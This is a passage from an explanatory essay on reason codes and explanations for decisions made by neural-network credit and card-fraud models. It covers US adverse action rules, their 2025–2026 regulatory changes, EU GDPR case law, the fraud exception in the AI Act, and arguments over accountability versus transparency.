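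Equifax tested one kind of approximation. McBurnett and colleagues built a neural network that predicts serious late payment from 30 facts about a consumer, and a simpler logistic regression model from the same facts. They compared the main reasons for each person's score in the two models. For 95% of consumers, the lists differed in content or order. One consumer lost the most points in the network for debts in collection. Use of bank cards came first in the simpler model's list but was not among the network's top four reasons, so paying down the cards might not have improved that person's score.

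The 95% figure overstates the disagreement, because it counts two lists with the same four reasons in a different order as a mismatch. But the scores also differed considerably, and consumers who scored 400 on the network scored anywhere from 348 to 563 on the simpler model. McBurnett and colleagues reasonably conclude that the reasons should come from the model that produced the score. Equifax sells such a model, a network trained so that each factor can affect the score in only one direction.

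They are less convincing when they reject every explanation that uses other consumers' data. The official comments accept two methods that depend on other applicants' average scores. Some comparison is unavoidable, since even counting points below the maximum compares the applicant with an imaginary person who earns every point.

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, including this circular and a 2023 one on the bureau's sample notices. In its Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and gave no specific objection to either circular.

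The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal didn't change. A lender still has to describe the factors it actually considered, and neither text exempts complicated models. The practical change is that the CFPB said it would limit its own enforcement to what the law requires, noting that state authorities and other federal agencies have overlapping powers. A refused applicant who receives a vague notice in 2026 therefore has much the same right as in 2022, but the CFPB is less likely to enforce it.

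The bureau also amended Regulation B itself in April 2026. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three core changes, none of which concerns the notices. The most important ends liability under the regulation for disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without intent to discriminate. The amendments took effect on 21 July, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*.

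The change weakens one use of adverse action notices. Suppose a lender's notices show that it often refuses people because of their type of employment, and these refusals affect one ethnic group far more than others. Before the change, that pattern could support a claim under Regulation B even if the lender meant no harm. Now the claimant has to show that the lender chose the factor to stand in for ethnicity. Housing law still allows claims based on effects, but it doesn't cover credit cards.

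State law is moving in the other direction. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), Colorado will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers and to show people all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or new account. Customers will also be able to correct mistakes. Regulation B requires a notice to give only the main reasons for a refusal, so access to all the data could expose an error in a factor that the notice omits. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. The right to see the data may help the furniture buyer no more than Regulation B does, because a refused purchase on an existing card is not a refusal of a loan or new account.

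### What bank regulators expect

Bank regulators can examine a model without giving its details to customers or thieves. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on model risk, the harm that a wrong or misused model can cause. They asked banks to test their models, monitor the results and have people who hadn't built a model challenge it. Because a bank might not get full access to a vendor's code, they suggested sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models as substitutes. A bank could therefore use a method like Klimasauskas's to study a network whose weights it couldn't see.

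Three federal agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's letter to examiners, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new version as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which regulates national banks, also rescinded 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The replacement guidance puts less pressure on banks. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC, the deposit insurer, as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* says the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. It therefore covers a fraud network like Falcon, but sets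 no enforceable standard for testing the network or the reasons given for its scores.

### Rights in the European Union

European law covers automated decisions based on their effect rather than on a list of credit transactions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which the law may authorise such decisions. Article 15 separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

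On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

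Klimasauskas's 1991 credit example contains almost exactly this information. It shows that the applicant would have passed with 10% more income, and that owning a home would have made hardly any difference. Levey's contributions are further from it, because even his unscaled figures show only what happens when a fact is missing, not when it has a better value.

The court also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides what the customer sees. National law can't rule out access in advance for all trade secrets.

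A European cardholder can use these rights after a refused purchase only if the computer alone made the decision and the effect was significant. Falcon's real-time version meets the first condition when it refuses a purchase before any analyst has seen the account. A token human review may not change this, because the court ruled in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A refusal that a five-minute call settles probably isn't significant, but a block that leaves someone abroad without money for several days may well be. The 2025 ruling concerned credit and leaves both questions open for card fraud.

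European payment law gives cardholders a more direct right to an explanation than US credit rules, which exclude refused purchases altogether. Under the payment services directive of 2015, a bank that blocks a card because it suspects fraud has to tell the customer about the block and the reasons for it, immediately afterwards at the latest. The bank can withhold this information if disclosure would compromise security, but it has to justify doing so. The directive doesn't require reasons as specific as those in an adverse action notice, however, so the customer may be told only that the bank suspected fraud.

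### The EU AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on uses it classifies as high-risk. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, but the Act expressly makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. Most of the high-risk duties have yet to take effect. They will require companies to control data quality, keep records, test accuracy and let people oversee the system. People significantly affected by a high-risk system's decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. None of these duties apply to fraud detectors covered by the exception, but the GDPR still applies to them.

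The usual argument for secrecy is that thieves could use explanations to avoid detection. Suppose an issuer refused every purchase above a fixed limit between $0 and $1,024. Even without an explanation, a thief with enough stolen cards could find the limit to within a dollar in ten attempts by halving the remaining range after each approval or refusal. Falcon is harder to probe because its score depends on perhaps 200 inputs and on each customer's habits, which the thief may not know. A reason such as "too many purchases in the past 24 hours" makes probing easier by identifying the input to change.

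Another argument for the exception is that issuers have to retrain their networks quickly when thieves change their methods. If each new version required weeks of documentation, the old one would keep missing frauds in the meantime. A wrongly refused purchase also tends to do less harm than a wrongly refused mortgage.

The first argument justifies less secrecy than it seems to. A bank can give the reason after confirming the customer's identity by telephone or in its app, which will usually shut out a thief with a stolen card number. This doesn't work if the customer is the fraudster and plans, for instance, to deny having made a purchase, so the bank would still need to withhold some details. But many of the high-risk duties, such as keeping records and counting how often the bank stops genuine customers, involve no disclosure to customers, so a thief learns nothing from them.

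Errors can also do more harm than a single refused purchase. If a bank closes an account on suspicion, the customer may miss rent or be unable to receive wages. The exception depends on the system's purpose, which the company itself describes, so a lender might be tempted to call a score a fraud score even though it also predicts who will fall behind on payments. The need for fast retraining is a reason to make testing quick, and perhaps automatic, as Falcon's monitoring of its detection and false-positive rates already was, but it is a weak reason to require no testing. On balance, the arguments support limiting what a bank tells customers and when, but not exempting it from duties towards regulators.

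### Two accounts of early explainable AI

When the GDPR made explanations a public issue, FICO presented Titan's Reason Reporter as early explainable AI. FICO did not mention Levey, whose SXSW biography credits only his own invention. The two accounts can both be true if they describe different years, but neither includes evidence from banks or analysts.

The label "explainable AI" fairly describes the calculations, and FICO's retelling is accurate about how early the technology was. But it gives a misleading impression of whom the technology served. FICO connects its system with a law that protects the people affected by a decision, although the screen it shows belongs to Falcon's case manager, where investigators read the reasons. A bank could have had excellent reason codes in 1996 without its customers knowing any more than before.

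Titan also intended his method for refused loans, where the applicant would receive the reasons. For card fraud, the company had a product that explained decisions to the people who made them. Such explanations can benefit customers indirectly if they help analysts recognise false alarms, but the experiments with three fraud analysts found no such improvement from modern explanations.

### Levey's argument for accountability without transparency

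Levey became a lawyer and president of the Committee for Justice, which campaigns for constitutionally limited government. In November 2017 he returned to the subject of his patent in the Wall Street Journal, with Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Levey and Hagemann (2017), in *Algorithms With Minds of Their Own*, argue that the main obstacle to controlling and accepting AI in the near future is its opacity, not the danger that it will turn against people. They want regulators to demand accountability, which they distinguish from transparency. Levey and Hagemann list four requirements:

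- **Explainability:** people receive reasons for a decision in non-technical language.
- **Confidence measures:** the system communicates how certain it is that a decision is accurate.
- **Regularity:** the system makes decisions in the same way every time.
- **Responsibility:** people have an accessible way to dispute decisions that harm them.

The first two closely resemble the functions Levey added to neural networks in 1990. *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?* (Stapp, 2018), an article from Hagemann's think tank, summarises the case against transparency. It argues that rules to make AI systems more open are well-intentioned but unlikely to achieve what their supporters want, and that accountability better balances consumer protection with innovation.

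Neural networks give this argument some support. A cardholder who received all of Falcon's weights couldn't work out from them why a purchase was declined. A short, accurate reason would be far more useful. Publishing the weights would also help thieves, who could test purchases on a copy of the network.

But weights are only one of the things that an issuer could disclose. Critics of secret scoring also ask for the data and the error rates, and here the four requirements are too weak. Suppose an issuer has 100,000 genuine customers, of whom 5,000 have recently moved to the country. In a year it wrongly blocks 1,000 customers:

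| Group | Customers | Wrongly blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent arrivals | 5,000 | 240 | 4.8% |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 760 | 0.8% |

An individual customer could not discover from the bank's explanation that recent arrivals were six times as likely to be blocked. This would be true even if every blocked customer received a true reason, such as "purchases in unfamiliar places", the network treated identical accounts identically, and the bank ran a good complaints service. Finding the disparity requires comparing outcomes across groups, using records for many customers.

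The requirement for confidence measures also depends on error rates, because a statement that a decision is 90% certain to be accurate is of little use until someone has checked that about nine in ten such decisions are right. Levey's own certainty measure, which was 100% for the wrongly flagged furniture buyer, wouldn't meet this requirement.

An investigation of COMPAS, the reoffending program that Rudin criticised, shows why outsiders want such records. In 2016, ProPublica journalists compared the program's scores with later arrests for thousands of people in a Florida county. Among those who didn't reoffend within two years, the program had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher-risk. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both arguments required scores and outcomes for many people, which the reasons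 for individual scores don't provide.

This kind of check doesn't require public disclosure. The law professor Frank Pasquale argued in *The Black Box Society* (2015) for "qualified transparency", which gives different audiences different amounts of information. A regulator or an independent auditor could receive a bank's fraud scores and outcomes in confidence and count the wrongly blocked customers in each group. The furniture buyer could receive a reason after proving who made the purchase. Thieves would see neither the cutoff nor the weights, so this arrangement would be compatible with Levey and Hagemann's objection to publishing them.
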